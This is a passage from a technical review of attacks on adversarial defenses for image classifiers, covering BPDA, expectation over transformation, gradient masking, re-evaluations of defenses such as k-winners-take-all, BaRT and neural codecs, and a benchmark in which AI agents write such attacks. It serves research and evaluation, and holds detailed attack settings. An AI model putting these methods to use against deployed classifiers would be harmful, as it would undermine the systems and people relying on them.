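The same thing happens with stronger defenses. Räber and colleagues attacked CRDR, the neural codec that adds realistic detail, using its true gradients and a budget of 8/255. At the high-realism setting, accuracy fell from 24% after ten steps to 6% after 400.

### What access the attack requires

To use the straight-through attack, an attacker needs the defended image and the classifier's gradient at that image. The attacker must be able to run the defense and see its output, but doesn't need its derivative, parameters or source code. If the defense is randomized, the attacker can make fresh random draws without knowing the ones the real system will use.

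Räber and colleagues define a gray-box attacker as someone with this access, who knows that the defense exists and can run it forward but can't compute gradients through it. Such an attacker can also train a U-Net to imitate the defense, because the training data are only inputs and outputs. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet pictures that a standard classifier still got right after a ten-step attack with a budget of 8/255. With no attack, the figures were 78.73 for Hyperprior (the codec trained to stay close to the original) and 61.72 for CRDR.

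| Attack | Runs the defense | Differentiates the defense | Hyperprior | CRDR, high realism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD on the classifier alone | no | no | 27.16 | 57.36 |
| Identity backward | yes | no | 3.18 | 50.77 |
| U-Net backward | yes | no | 0.02 | 26.64 |
| PGD through the codec | yes | yes | 78.72 | 23.92 |

Against Hyperprior, PGD through the codec was useless, and forward access was enough to break the defense almost completely. Räber and colleagues call the bottom row a white-box attack, but 78.72% is the accuracy against only one method. A white-box attacker may also use the other three, so Hyperprior's white-box accuracy is at most 0.02%. Against CRDR, exact gradients helped and the attacker who used the identity was much weaker, so permission to run a defense doesn't guarantee that an attacker can break it.

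Some threat models do rule out the straight-through attack. An attacker who can only send pictures to a remote service and read the labels has neither the defended image nor the classifier's gradient. An attacker who doesn't know that a defense exists, such as the gray-box attacker of Guo and colleagues, can't use the attack either.

### Attacks designed after the defense

An attacker using BPDA chooses a stand-in to suit the particular defense after reading the defenders' paper, while the defenders had no such chance to study the attack. This advantage is part of what researchers mean by an adaptive attack, though it may look unfair. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that is constructed after the defense has been fully specified, exploits knowledge of the defense, and is restricted only by the threat model.

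Designing the attack after the defense reflects how attacks happen in practice, since a company has to release its system before anyone can attack it. Going second also lets the attacker adapt existing attacks, which researchers tuned against earlier defenses. Carlini and colleagues warn that these attacks may work badly against a new design if they are left on their default settings. If the defenders change their system in response to an attack, they need another adaptive attack against the new version. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to evaluating a trained model on its test data.

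An attacker who tries a hundred methods still has to produce images that the real defense gets wrong, so tailoring an attack doesn't raise the chance of a false positive the way running many statistical analyses does. Tailoring is more of a problem when ranking defenses. If experts spend weeks on one defense and run only a standard attack on another, their accuracies under attack don't show which defense is better.

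Carlini and colleagues go further and see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defense. They consider resisting such an attacker a bare minimum that implies nothing about later attacks. This is a judgment about which claims are worth making. They also hold that attacks must respect the stated threat model, and by that rule BPDA doesn't refute a claim that covers only unaware attackers.

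### Thirteen defenses re-examined

By 2020, most researchers who proposed a defense were also running adaptive attacks on it. Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 defenses from three leading machine learning conferences to illustrate different ideas, all with claims of white-box robustness. They got past all 13 with techniques that were already well known, using only the norms covered by each defense's robustness claims.

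Several defenders had tested their own defenses with BPDA. ME-Net discards random pixels and reconstructs the image, and its defenders used BPDA for the reconstruction but didn't average over the random choices. Tramèr and colleagues added the averaging and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 15% at a budget of 8/255. Another group had built a detector of adversarial examples and tested it with a four-part loss, using BPDA for the two parts that weren't differentiable. Tramèr and colleagues dropped that loss and used a simpler search, which reduced accuracy to below 1%. They recommend BPDA as a last resort, because every added component is another place for an attack to go wrong. By this time the dispute was often about whether the defenders' use of BPDA had been strong enough, and both sides assumed that using it was fair.

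Some of the defenses lost much less accuracy. *Mixup Inference* averages a network's predictions over random blends of the input with other images. Combined with adversarial training, its accuracy under attack fell from a reported 57% to 43.9%, about the same as the baseline model's 42.5%. Tramèr and colleagues say they don't regard the underlying techniques as worthless.

### k-winners-take-all

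One of the 13 defenses was a deliberate attempt to make gradients useless. A standard network passes each layer's outputs through a function that sets negative values to zero. The k-winners-take-all network instead keeps the *k* largest outputs of a layer and sets all the others to zero:

$$\phi_k(\mathbf{y})_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } \mathbf{y} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

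Suppose a layer produces 3.00, 2.99 and 0.50, and *k* is 1. The next layer receives (3.00, 0, 0). If a tiny change to the image raises the second output to 3.01, the next layer receives (0, 3.01, 0), which may be a completely different signal. Backpropagation computes the gradient with the choice of winners held fixed, so the gradient doesn't reflect this switch. Unlike the gradient of rounding, it isn't zero, but it is accurate only for changes too small to alter the winners.

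Tramèr and colleagues began with ordinary PGD, using 400 steps where the defense's original evaluation had used no more than 40. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. When they plotted the network's scores along a random direction, they saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, all within a change of 0.1% to the input.

Their solution was to smooth the jumps out by measuring how the loss changes over a wider region. They describe an estimate from finite differences, which in its standard form is

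$$\hat{g}(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2 M}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2} \delta_j\left[L(f(x+\delta_j), y) - L(f(x-\delta_j), y)\right]$$

Each δⱼ is a random change to the whole image, and the attacker runs the network with the change added and with it subtracted. The estimate gives more weight to changes that affect the loss more. The formula in the longer version of the paper instead averages backpropagated gradients at the changed images, which would miss the jumps and doesn't match the paper's description. Tramèr and colleagues used *M* = 20,000 changes per step, with a standard deviation σ of 8/255, and took 100 steps. With finite differences, this takes two million runs of the network for each image.

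At this standard deviation, about a third of the pixel changes in each random draw exceed the 8/255 budget. This doesn't violate the threat model, which restricts the image the attacker submits, not the ones the attacker tries on a private copy.

The attack reduced the accuracy of the ordinary k-winners-take-all network from a claimed 13.1% to 0%, and that of the adversarially trained version from 50.0% to 0.16%. Adding k-winners-take-all had made the network less robust than adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues explain that this can happen because a network doesn't learn to resist adversarial examples that the attack used during training can't find. *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a tutorial for the security-testing library SecML-Torch, now uses k-winners-take-all as an example of a defense that hid adversarial examples without removing them.

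Before publishing, Tramèr and colleagues wrote to the researchers behind all 13 defenses and offered to share code or adversarial examples. They received replies for 12 of the defenses, all confirming that the evaluations were accurate, and no reply for the other. An attack can work without being fair, so these confirmations are only indirect evidence of fairness. But the researchers who replied knew their own threat models best and had the most reason to object if an attack had gone outside them.

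### Warning signs and automatic tests

If masking can make a weak classifier look strong, evaluators need ways to notice when a gradient attack has failed for the wrong reason. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- a single-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps;
- a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack;
- an attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images;
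- random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none;
- a larger budget doesn't lead to more successes.

A properly working gradient attack shouldn't produce any of these five results. Hyperprior shows the last one clearly. Räber and colleagues attacked it for 400 steps using its own gradients and measured 79.1% accuracy at a budget of 2/255 and 77.8% at 16/255, although the larger budget allows eight times as much change. The defense with error-correcting codes showed an even clearer sign, with a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5. As Carlini and colleagues note, that budget lets an attacker turn any picture into the same solid gray. A classifier that sees the same gray picture every time can't do better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy with ten equally common classes.

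These signs can show that an attack has failed, but a defense may still be ineffective when none of them appear. Carlini and colleagues recommend considering BPDA for non-differentiable components in their longer checklist, but they say an ineffective defense could probably satisfy every item.

AutoAttack, a widely used software package, automates part of this work. *RobustBench*, a 2021 paper by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues about a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, describes it as four attacks run in sequence, each on the images that the previous ones failed to get misclassified. Two are versions of PGD with automatic step sizes, a third searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and the last, Square Attack, is a black-box method.

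When Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a k-winners-take-all model, Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points beyond the gradient attacks. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 18.50% overall, and restarting Square Attack 30 times reduced it to 7.40%. They then built the second warning sign into the software, which now warns users whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points. It also warns them when the standard test can't handle a model of that type. Even 7.40% is well above the 0.16% that Tramèr and colleagues reached with an attack designed for the defense, and they argue that no automatic tool can replace such attacks.

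*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a failure of these safeguards. It puts a differentiable network in front of a classifier and finds that the combination masks gradients to a surprising degree, even though it has no component, such as JPEG, that would be expected to mask them. It also combines such models into a randomized ensemble. For randomized models, AutoAttack prints what the paper calls an "easy-to-miss warning" and suggests a different version of the test, but that version contains only gradient attacks, which masking can defeat. A variant of BPDA succeeds nearly 100% of the time.

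### Rules that exclude non-differentiable defenses

RobustBench deals with the problem by restricting which models may enter. Croce and colleagues require a classifier to have gradients that are generally nonzero, to always give the same output for the same input, and to contain no optimization loop. The first condition rules out defenses that round their inputs. They explain that black-box attacks are weaker substitutes for gradient attacks, and that BPDA "can hardly be standardized" because somebody has to adapt it to each defense. The project's package page, whose tables include models from 2024, still lists all three conditions, with an exception for defenses with provable guarantees.

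Critics could object that such rules exclude a whole class of defenses by definition. Defenses based on rounding, for example, aren't eligible for the leaderboard, so their absence from the top places isn't evidence that they don't work. Croce and colleagues conceded that the restrictions might bias the leaderboard, and promised to lift them if reliable standard tests became available. They considered trustworthy figures more important than accepting every kind of defense. They also knew of no defense relying solely on zero gradients that achieved competitive robustness.

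The first condition is also a poor test for masking. K-winners-take-all passed because its gradients aren't zero, even though its designers set out to make them useless. The rules also exclude ME-Net, which is randomized but seems to have some real robustness. Tramèr and colleagues couldn't get its accuracy below 15% even when they removed the preprocessing. That is far below the 73.71% of the best CIFAR-10 model on the package page at the same budget, so the leaderboard probably isn't missing a serious competitor there. Still, the rules exclude these defenses because nobody has a standard way to test them, and each one needs an adaptive attack before anyone can say how robust it is.

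## The case that a missing gradient is a protection

Croce and colleagues kept non-differentiable defenses off their leaderboard because they are hard to attack in a standard way, and Guo and colleagues recommended them for much the same reason. Guo and colleagues argued that a transformation protects a classifier only if attackers can't build it into their attacks. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, is weak by this standard because an attacker can backpropagate through it. They thought a strong transformation should be non-differentiable and random, and that this would hinder even an attacker who knows which transformation is used.

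### Total variation minimization and image quilting

Guo and colleagues' two preferred transformations have both properties. Total variation minimization discards about half of the pixel values at random and rebuilds the simplest image that agrees with the rest. If *m* is a random mask with a 1 for every value kept and a 0 for every value discarded, the rebuilt image is the *z* that minimizes

$$\|m \odot (z - x)\|_2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(z)$$

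TV measures how much neighbouring rows and columns of the image differ, and λ is 0.03. Adversarial perturbations add fine variation, which the second term penalizes. (The formula printed in the paper inverts the mask, so the image would have to agree with the discarded values, but this makes no difference because half of all values are discarded at random.) To differentiate this defense, an attacker would have to differentiate the solution of a minimization problem that changes with every draw of the mask.

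Image quilting rebuilds a picture from patches of 5 by 5 pixels, taken from a database of a million clean ones. The random version finds the ten closest matches for each part of the picture and picks one of them at random. The result contains no pixel the attacker has touched, and the choice of patch has no derivative. Guo and colleagues foresaw that attackers might use differentiable approximations, and cited a method for smoothing discrete choices. They expected the graph cut, a step that hides the seams between patches, to complicate this. But the straight-through attack replaces the whole procedure with the identity function, so it doesn't need to approximate the individual steps. If anything, the graph cut helps this attack by keeping the quilted picture close to the original.

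They argued that randomness helps because an attacker has to find one perturbation that works on every image the transformation might produce, which is harder than fooling the classifier on a single image. They considered randomness "particularly crucial" and expected it to make their two transformations stronger than JPEG compression or bit-depth reduction, which always give the same output for the same input.

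They also thought adversarial training was at a disadvantage. An adversarially trained network is differentiable, so every standard attack applies to it directly, and its training prepares it for one particular attack. Their comparison used ensemble adversarial training, which trains a network on images generated by a single-step attack on several other networks. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet images classified correctly.

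| Attack | Ensemble adversarial training | Quilting | Total variation minimization | Cropping and rescaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80.3 | 69.7 | 66.3 | 65.4 |
| Single-step | 69.2 | 39.6 | 31.4 | 49.5 |
| Iterated version of the same | 5.1 | 33.2 | 41.0 | 43.9 |
| DeepFool | 1.8 | 34.5 | 44.7 | 44.9 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 22.2 | 30.5 | 48.4 | 41.1 |

The adversarially trained network did best against the attack it had trained on and very badly against two of the three iterative ones. This supports the complaint about overspecialized training, but it isn't evidence for or against the value of a missing gradient. The attacker in these tests didn't know about the transformations, so it made no difference whether they were differentiable. Cropping and rescaling, which is random but differentiable, did better than quilting under all four attacks.

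Guo and colleagues acknowledged that hiding the transformation from the attacker favored their defense. Comparing it with ensemble adversarial training also favored it, since that method, according to Athalye and colleagues, was claimed to provide only black-box security. The PGD-based training of Mądry and colleagues is a better test of whether differentiability is a weakness, and its accuracy held up when others attacked it with exact gradients. When Athalye and colleagues combined BPDA with averaging over random draws, the accuracy of Guo and colleagues' strongest defense fell to 0%.

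### Too many patterns to attack

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, based their case on the effort an attack would take. Their defense randomly resizes and pads the input, with 12,528 combinations of size and position. They reasoned that a small change of scale or position would spoil the perturbations from iterative attacks, which tend to be fitted closely to one network.

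The defense needs no retraining and barely lowers accuracy on ordinary images. With it added, four networks kept between 97.3% and 99.3% accuracy on images they had all classified correctly before. It also worked very well against attackers who ignored it. The Carlini–Wagner attack reduced one network, Inception-v3, to 0% accuracy, but the defended version classified 96.9% of the same images correctly. Combined with an adversarially trained network, the defense came second among 107 teams in a 2017 contest, a result also recorded in the organizers' report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018). Adversarial training alone came 56th.

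Xie and colleagues recognized that the strongest attacker would consider every combination. They dismissed this approach as "computationally impossible", because an attack on so many combinations at once would take extremely long and might never converge. They instead tested attackers who used one fixed combination or a small fixed set, and the best of these attacks left Inception-v3 with 32.8% accuracy.

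Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 0.0% with EOT, using perturbations of at most 0.031 and counting an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. They also attempted the harder task of making the classifier output a label chosen in advance, and succeeded on every image.

The attack was practical because it never had to process all 12,528 combinations at once. The accuracy of an average over random draws depends on the number of draws and how much the gradients vary, and hardly at all on how many combinations exist. An attacker who takes 1,000 steps with ten new draws at each computes 10,000 gradients in total, but only ten per step. Many combinations also differ only by a one-pixel shift, so a perturbation that works on a varied sample will usually work on the others.

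### Outputs that don't resemble the input

Later designers turned to an assumption behind the straight-through estimator, that the defended picture looks much like the original. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, pointed out that a defense doesn't need this resemblance as long as the classifier gives the same label. They proposed that a transformation *g* should

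- leave the classifier's answers on ordinary images unchanged;
- produce an output very different from its input;
- be random;
- be non-differentiable.

Their best defense starts with a version of JPEG whose quantization table suits neural networks better than human eyes. It then lays a grid over the picture from a random corner, with line spacing that varies randomly by up to 15%, and stretches or squeezes every cell to a standard size. The picture comes out slightly warped, but most of its content has moved.

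Qiu and colleagues tested it on 100 ImageNet pictures, counting an attack as successful only if it produced a label chosen in advance. BPDA succeeded on 2% of the pictures, and BPDA combined with EOT on 7%. The combined attack also lowered accuracy from 95% to 58%, so it caused many errors that did not count as successes. An attack aimed at any wrong label might have caused even more.

Qiu and colleagues call the difference between a defense's input and output the "essential property" for stopping these attacks, but their measurements cast doubt on this. Their version of random resizing changes pictures by 0.227 on average, more than the grid defense's 0.194, yet the combined attack succeeded against random resizing every time within 50 rounds. They credit the compression step with making up for the grid defense's smaller change.

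They also describe BPDA only with the identity as the stand-in, although an attacker can choose any function that resembles the defense, such as 1 − *x* for the inverted two-pixel picture. The grid distortion is more complicated, but once the random numbers are fixed, every output pixel comes from a known place in the input. An attacker can therefore differentiate through each distortion exactly and use the identity only for the JPEG step. It isn't clear whether the combined attack did this. Qiu and colleagues attribute its failure to the lack of resemblance, which suggests that it used the identity for the whole defense.

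Another of their attacks applied EOT to the grid distortion but ignored the compression, and tried each resulting picture on the full defense. It succeeded on 40% of the pictures after 50 rounds and on 90% after 10,000 rounds, which took 19 hours and 54 minutes. They called the attack "not very practical", mainly because of the computation it needed. But it had succeeded on half of the pictures by round 59, which would take about 7 minutes at the same rate, and on 70% by round 207, which would take about 25 minutes. The paper's abstract gives a success rate below 7% for the strongest attacks, a figure that excludes this one.

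Repeating the compression makes the attack much slower. When the picture was compressed three times, the attack took 216 rounds to reach 30% and still hadn't reached 50% after 10,000. However, this attacker never uses the compressed picture to guide the search. Räber and colleagues found that an attack on ordinary JPEG became far stronger once the codec was in the forward pass, so these figures probably overstate how many rounds a better attack would need.

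### A defense made of adversarial examples

The transformation in Xiao and Zheng (2019), *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure*, is much harder to imitate. Before classifying a picture, the defense attacks it. It has a small second network *f_b*, and looks for an image that this network will mislabel:

$$g(x) \approx \arg\min_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le 0.2} \ell(f_b(x'), y_L)$$

Here *y_L* is the class to which *f_b* assigns the lowest probability for the original picture. The search starts from a random point within a limit of 0.2 and takes 13 PGD steps. That limit is more than six times the attacker's budget of 0.031, so the search leaves visible noise. The main classifier is trained on pictures processed the same way.

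Xiao and Zheng considered each of the techniques that had broken earlier defenses. Every step of the defense's search contains a sign function and a projection, so an attacker using BPDA has to approximate both each time, and the errors accumulate. When they tried this attack, it worked if the defense took only one or two steps and mostly failed if it took more than five.

They also tested the identity as a stand-in while varying how long *f_b* had trained. With an untrained *f_b*, the noise largely averaged out over the random starts, leaving the average output within 0.005 of the input, and the attack reduced accuracy to 30.6%. After 20 rounds of training, the average output was 0.136 from the input and accuracy under attack was 62.9%. With an adversarially trained *f_b*, accuracy under attack rose to 80.5%. This is good evidence that the identity becomes a worse stand-in as the output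 moves away from the input. It doesn't show that adversarial examples became rarer, because an attack that failed to find them would produce the same figures.

A network trained to imitate the transformation was even less effective, lowering accuracy by less than one percentage point. Xiao and Zheng then tried black-box attacks. The transfer attack builds adversarial examples on a separate network, while HopSkipJump and GenAttack repeatedly query the defended classifier. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 0.031.

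| Defense | No attack | Gradient attacks | Transfer | HopSkipJump | GenAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 81.7 | 42.7 (PGD) | 77.5 | 72.1 | 78.4 |
| Xiao and Zheng | 82.9 | 80.2 (BPDA) | 78.1 | 82.0 | 81.9 |

Taken at face value, these results mean the defense keeps almost all of its accuracy and is nearly twice as robust as adversarial training. It also trains in 82 minutes instead of 460. But the most successful attack on it was a black-box one, which Athalye and colleagues list as a warning sign. In the top row, these black-box attacks left the adversarially trained network's accuracy at 72% or higher, while PGD brought it down to 42.7%. A defense that scores around 80% against black-box attacks could therefore have much lower true robustness.

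Xiao and Zheng tried to measure the transformation's derivative directly by changing one pixel at a time. Very small changes had no effect, and larger ones gave results that varied wildly. K-winners-take-all networks have similarly jagged outputs, and Tramèr and colleagues defeated them by averaging the loss over thousands of large random changes to the image. That method doesn't require the transformation to have a usable derivative. An attacker could also target *f_b*, an ordinary differentiable network, because changing its least likely class would redirect the whole search.

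### What an obstacle is worth

A more modest version of the case accepts that adversarial examples still exist and that experts can find them. Real attackers have limited skill and time, and if an attack takes days of specialist work, some will give up or look for an easier target. Qiu and colleagues come close to this argument when they dismiss as too slow an attack that succeeds on 90% of pictures. The argument is strongest for a defense like random resizing, which places almost no burden on its user.

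These attacks are difficult to find. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando et al., 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Their designers knew them better than anyone, and most had a strong interest in testing them properly.

However, only the first attacker has to do the difficult part. Athalye and colleagues released code for their attacks along with their own versions of the defenses, so the next attacker needs much less skill. Difficulty therefore protects a defender only if nobody has published an attack, or if the defender can change the defense faster than people can adapt the attack.

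A missing gradient can also hurt the defender, because adversarial training needs strong attacks to learn from and these become harder to produce. One network with thermometer encoding was trained on examples from an attack that the encoding's inventors had designed for its discrete codes. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 80%. BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for adversarial training without the encoding. Other obstacles lower accuracy even without an attack. Xiao and Zheng's defense reduces it from 92.9% to 82.9% on unaltered pictures.

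### Attacks written by AI agents

The argument from limited skill also depends on skilled work staying scarce. *AutoAdvExBench* measures whether AI agents can do this work. An agent receives a defense's source code, a working version of the defended classifier and 1,000 images, and must write a program that produces adversarial examples. The benchmark has 51 implementations of defenses from published research and 24 from a self-study course, which rewrote known defenses to make them easy to analyze. One suggested measure counts an attack as successful if it cuts accuracy to less than half its normal level, which is a lower standard than a complete break.

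General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses. Carlini, Rando and colleagues then built an agent that works in stages. It first gets the defense running, then makes it differentiable, then tries a single gradient step, and finally runs a full iterative attack. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, it got this far on the 51 research defenses:

| Stage | Defenses that passed |
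| --- | --- |
| Defense runs correctly | 31 |
| Gradient available | 22 |
| Single-step attack works | 13 |
| Iterative attack works | 11 |

Missing or misleading gradients were an obstacle for the agent. It failed on 20 of the 31 defenses it could run, nearly always because it couldn't find a differentiable replacement for some component or because the gradient it had was useless. One model wrote a custom gradient that returned the sum of the input pixels. When a gradient pointed in an unhelpful direction, the agent never worked out how to fix it. Giving models the paper that had already broken a defense didn't help much.

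But the agent failed on another 20 defenses before it got as far as computing gradients, because it couldn't get them to run correctly. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for the first version of TensorFlow, an old machine learning library, and the models spent most of their time calling functions that this version doesn't have. Old software stopped these agents at least as reliably as a missing gradient did, but nobody would say it makes a classifier robust. Both obstacles depended on how well the models of early 2025 could program.

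That changed quickly. The best agent in the March 2025 version of the paper broke 21% of the research defenses. In the conference version that July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported 30% for a newer model, Claude Opus 4, and 37% for a combination of agents. The combination broke 87% of the rewritten course defenses. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these figures are a minimum for what an agent can do now. In the March experiments, attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, depending on the model. Testing all 75 defenses took between 24 and 56 hours on a machine with one graphics processor. At those prices, an attacker who can't write an attack can pay for hundreds of attempts.

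## The case that approximated gradients are too weak a test

Supporters of a third position accept that BPDA is fair. But even when skilled researchers run the attack, they don't trust a defense's high accuracy against it, because a better attack might have succeeded on many of the images where BPDA failed. Sitawarin and colleagues found that BPDA had made one well-known defense look about twice as robust as it was.

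### What a failed attack shows

A successful attack produces an adversarial example that anyone can check, but a failed attack doesn't show that none exists. There may be no adversarial example within the perturbation budget, or the attack may have missed one because the approximated gradient pointed in the wrong direction, the attacker took too few steps or steps that were too long, or random variation obscured the gradient. The published accuracy counts the image as robust in all of these cases.

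An evaluator can run several attacks and count an image as broken if any of them works. If *R*ⱼ is the accuracy left by attack *j*, and *R*\* is the accuracy under the worst possible attack, then for a classifier without randomness

$$R^{*} \le \frac{\text{number of images on which every attack fails}}{\text{number of images}} \le \min_j R_j$$

Suppose one attack breaks images 1 to 50 out of 100 and another breaks images 31 to 80. Each alone leaves an accuracy of 50%, but together they leave 20%. Testing a defense against a single version of BPDA gives only one upper bound on *R*\*, with no indication of how far above *R*\* it lies.

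No experiment can meet this standard, since somebody might always invent a better attack, but some failed attacks are more informative than others. A large hidden weakness is less likely when the gradients are exact, more steps don't help the attack, and several unrelated methods reach about the same accuracy. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues has held up in this way. Five years after its inventors tested it on CIFAR-10, Sitawarin and colleagues measured almost the same accuracy, 45.3%. There is much less evidence for the robustness of a defense that has only survived BPDA with one stand-in.

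### BaRT and its imitation networks

Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), a defense from 2019, draws transformations at random from a large pool and applies them to a picture in random order. The pool includes added noise, cropping, JPEG compression and reduced colour precision, each with random settings. Its inventors reported a 24-fold improvement in robust accuracy over earlier defenses. They had attacked BaRT with BPDA, using small networks to imitate most of the transformations, including many they could have differentiated exactly.

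Sitawarin and colleagues built their own version because the original code and weights weren't public. They tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255, 40 PGD steps and averaging over random draws. They also built a version with only differentiable transformations. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly.

| Gradient used by the attack | All 26 transformations | Only the 21 differentiable ones |
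| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 88.10 | 87.43 |
| Imitation networks for most transformations | 52.32 | 65.28 |
| Identity for every transformation | 36.49 | 41.25 |
| Exact where possible, imitation networks elsewhere | 25.24 | not applicable |
| Exact throughout | not possible | 26.06 |

The right-hand column is the clearest evidence against the original test. The version in that column had no missing gradients, yet the imitation networks left its accuracy at 65%, while exact gradients reduced it to 26%. The 39-point difference came entirely from the attacker's choice of gradient. The best attacks also left the two versions with almost the same accuracy, so the five non-differentiable transformations seem to have added no robustness.

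The most successful attack on the full defense still used BPDA, but only where a derivative was missing. The results are therefore stronger evidence against careless approximation than against approximation itself. Sitawarin and colleagues go further, calling BPDA unreliable for non-differentiable image transformations and advising designers of random defenses to use only differentiable transformations so that others can test them properly. This would make evaluation easier, but it doesn't help evaluators judge defenses that already contain a non-differentiable step.

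### When exact gradients fall short

Sitawarin and colleagues then followed their own advice and tried to build the strongest random defense they could. They started with 33 transformations, replaced the non-differentiable ones with smooth versions such as Shin and Song's JPEG, and used an automatic search to tune how often and how strongly the defense applied each one. The usual attack, PGD with averaging over random draws, reduced accuracy on Imagenette only from 89.04% to 70.79%. All the gradients were exact, so a poor approximation couldn't explain the attack's failure this time.

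The cause was noise. The gradient for one random draw differed greatly from the gradient for the next, and an average over a small sample still varied a lot. The researchers made three changes to reduce this variation or its effects. The usual attack computes a loss for each draw and averages the losses. Theirs averages the network's raw scores over *n* draws and then computes a single loss:

$$L = \max_{j \neq y} F_j - F_y, \qquad F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(t(x;\theta_i))$$

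Here *F*ⱼ is the average score for class *j*, and the loss is positive when some wrong class has a higher average than the correct class *y*. They also gave more weight to the gradient that passes through the network's skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. Finally, they used an optimizer that keeps several running averages of past gradients, some of which give more weight to older gradients than others.

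Together these changes reduced accuracy from 70.79% to 6.34%. The new optimizer alone reduced it to 23%, and the other two changes without any running averages reduced it to 51%. AutoAttack, the standard test suite, left it at 85.46%, even with averaging over ten draws. One reason is that AutoAttack normally stops attacking an image after the first wrong label, which a random defense may produce by chance.

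The new attack made much less difference on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 33.83% under the usual attack and 29.91% under the new one. So a weak attack sometimes gives a nearly correct figure, but nobody could have known from the usual attack alone that its CIFAR-10 figure was about right and its Imagenette figure was off by 64 points.

The new attack also needed more than 1,000 steps before accuracy levelled off, which made it too slow for adversarial training. When Sitawarin and colleagues trained the defense against a 50-step version, its robust accuracy on Imagenette rose only to 8.68%, compared with 37.10% for ordinary adversarial training.

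### Randomness and the cost in accuracy

Older random defenses could be broken with simpler attacks than the ones originally used. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues repeated successful attacks on five of them without averaging, using a single random draw at each step. The original attack on one of Guo and colleagues' defenses computed 30,000 gradients per image. With 1,000 gradients and a much smaller step size, it still succeeded on 99.0% of images. Against the random resizing of Xie and colleagues, 200 gradients were enough for 100%. Success rates for the other three were between 96.1% and 100%.

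This happens because many small steps, each with a new random draw, also average over the randomness. In another test, the defense rotated each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. Attacks using ten steps with five draws each and fifty steps with one draw each both succeeded on every image. For these defenses, an evaluator who didn't average several draws at each step but chose a sensible step size would have reached the right conclusion. Averaging at each step helps when a defense is more random, as BaRT is.

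Gao and colleagues also argue that highly random defenses gain robustness by making the classifier less consistent, and lose it again when designers restore that consistency. They prove this for a simple case. An input is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the classifier looks only at its sign. The attacker may move the number by ε. The defense adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. With ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, their formulas give these percentages:

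| Version | Correct without attack | Still correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defense | 84.1 | 69.1 | 82.2 |
| Defense, classifier unchanged | 71.1 | 60.9 | 85.7 |
| Defense, classifier adjusted to it | 76.0 | 63.8 | 83.9 |
| Adjusted classifier, majority vote over many draws | 84.1 | 69.1 | 82.2 |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness as the share in the last column. By that measure, the defense helps at first, and the benefit shrinks as training and voting make the classifier more consistent. But the middle column shows that in this example the defense never increases the number of correct answers under attack. It raises the share that survive by causing the classifier to get many of the vulnerable images wrong before the attack begins. This matters for any study that measures an attack's success only on images that the classifier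 first got right.

### Realistic compression

Räber and colleagues agree that a single approximate attack isn't enough to test a defense, but they argue that some defenses really are robust. Some of the codecs they tested, including CRDR, have an adjustable "realism" setting that controls how much plausible detail the codec generates. Accuracy under attack was higher at the high setting, and the researchers conclude that this isn't due to gradient masking.

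Besides the identity, the U-Net and the codec's own gradient (for JPEG, Shin and Song's approximation), they tried a fourth method on codecs with a realism setting. This form of BPDA runs the defense at its true setting but takes the gradient from the same codec at whichever other setting lowers accuracy most. The table shows a ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

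| Defense | No attack | Identity | U-Net | Codec's own gradient | Gradient from another setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JPEG | 70.30 | 18.70 | 5.19 | 8.72 | not applicable |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02 | 39.36 | 28.96 | 16.30 | 16.30 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72 | 56.36 | 47.62 | 35.88 | 34.50 |

An evaluator who used only the identity would have concluded that high-realism CRDR lost about five points under attack, when it lost at least 27. MRIC, another codec with adjustable realism, showed the same pattern under its own gradient, with 26.68% at low realism and 39.00% at high realism.

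Most of these attacks were short. Räber and colleagues give ten steps as their default, although their list of settings gives 100 for the U-Net attack, which may explain part of its advantage over the identity. They also ran the attack with the codec's own gradient for longer, on 5,000 images:

| Steps | CRDR, low realism | CRDR, high realism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 16.24 | 36.10 |
| 50 | 9.38 | 23.30 |
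| 100 | 8.24 | 20.84 |
| 200 | 7.70 | 19.94 |
| 400 | 7.68 | 19.22 |

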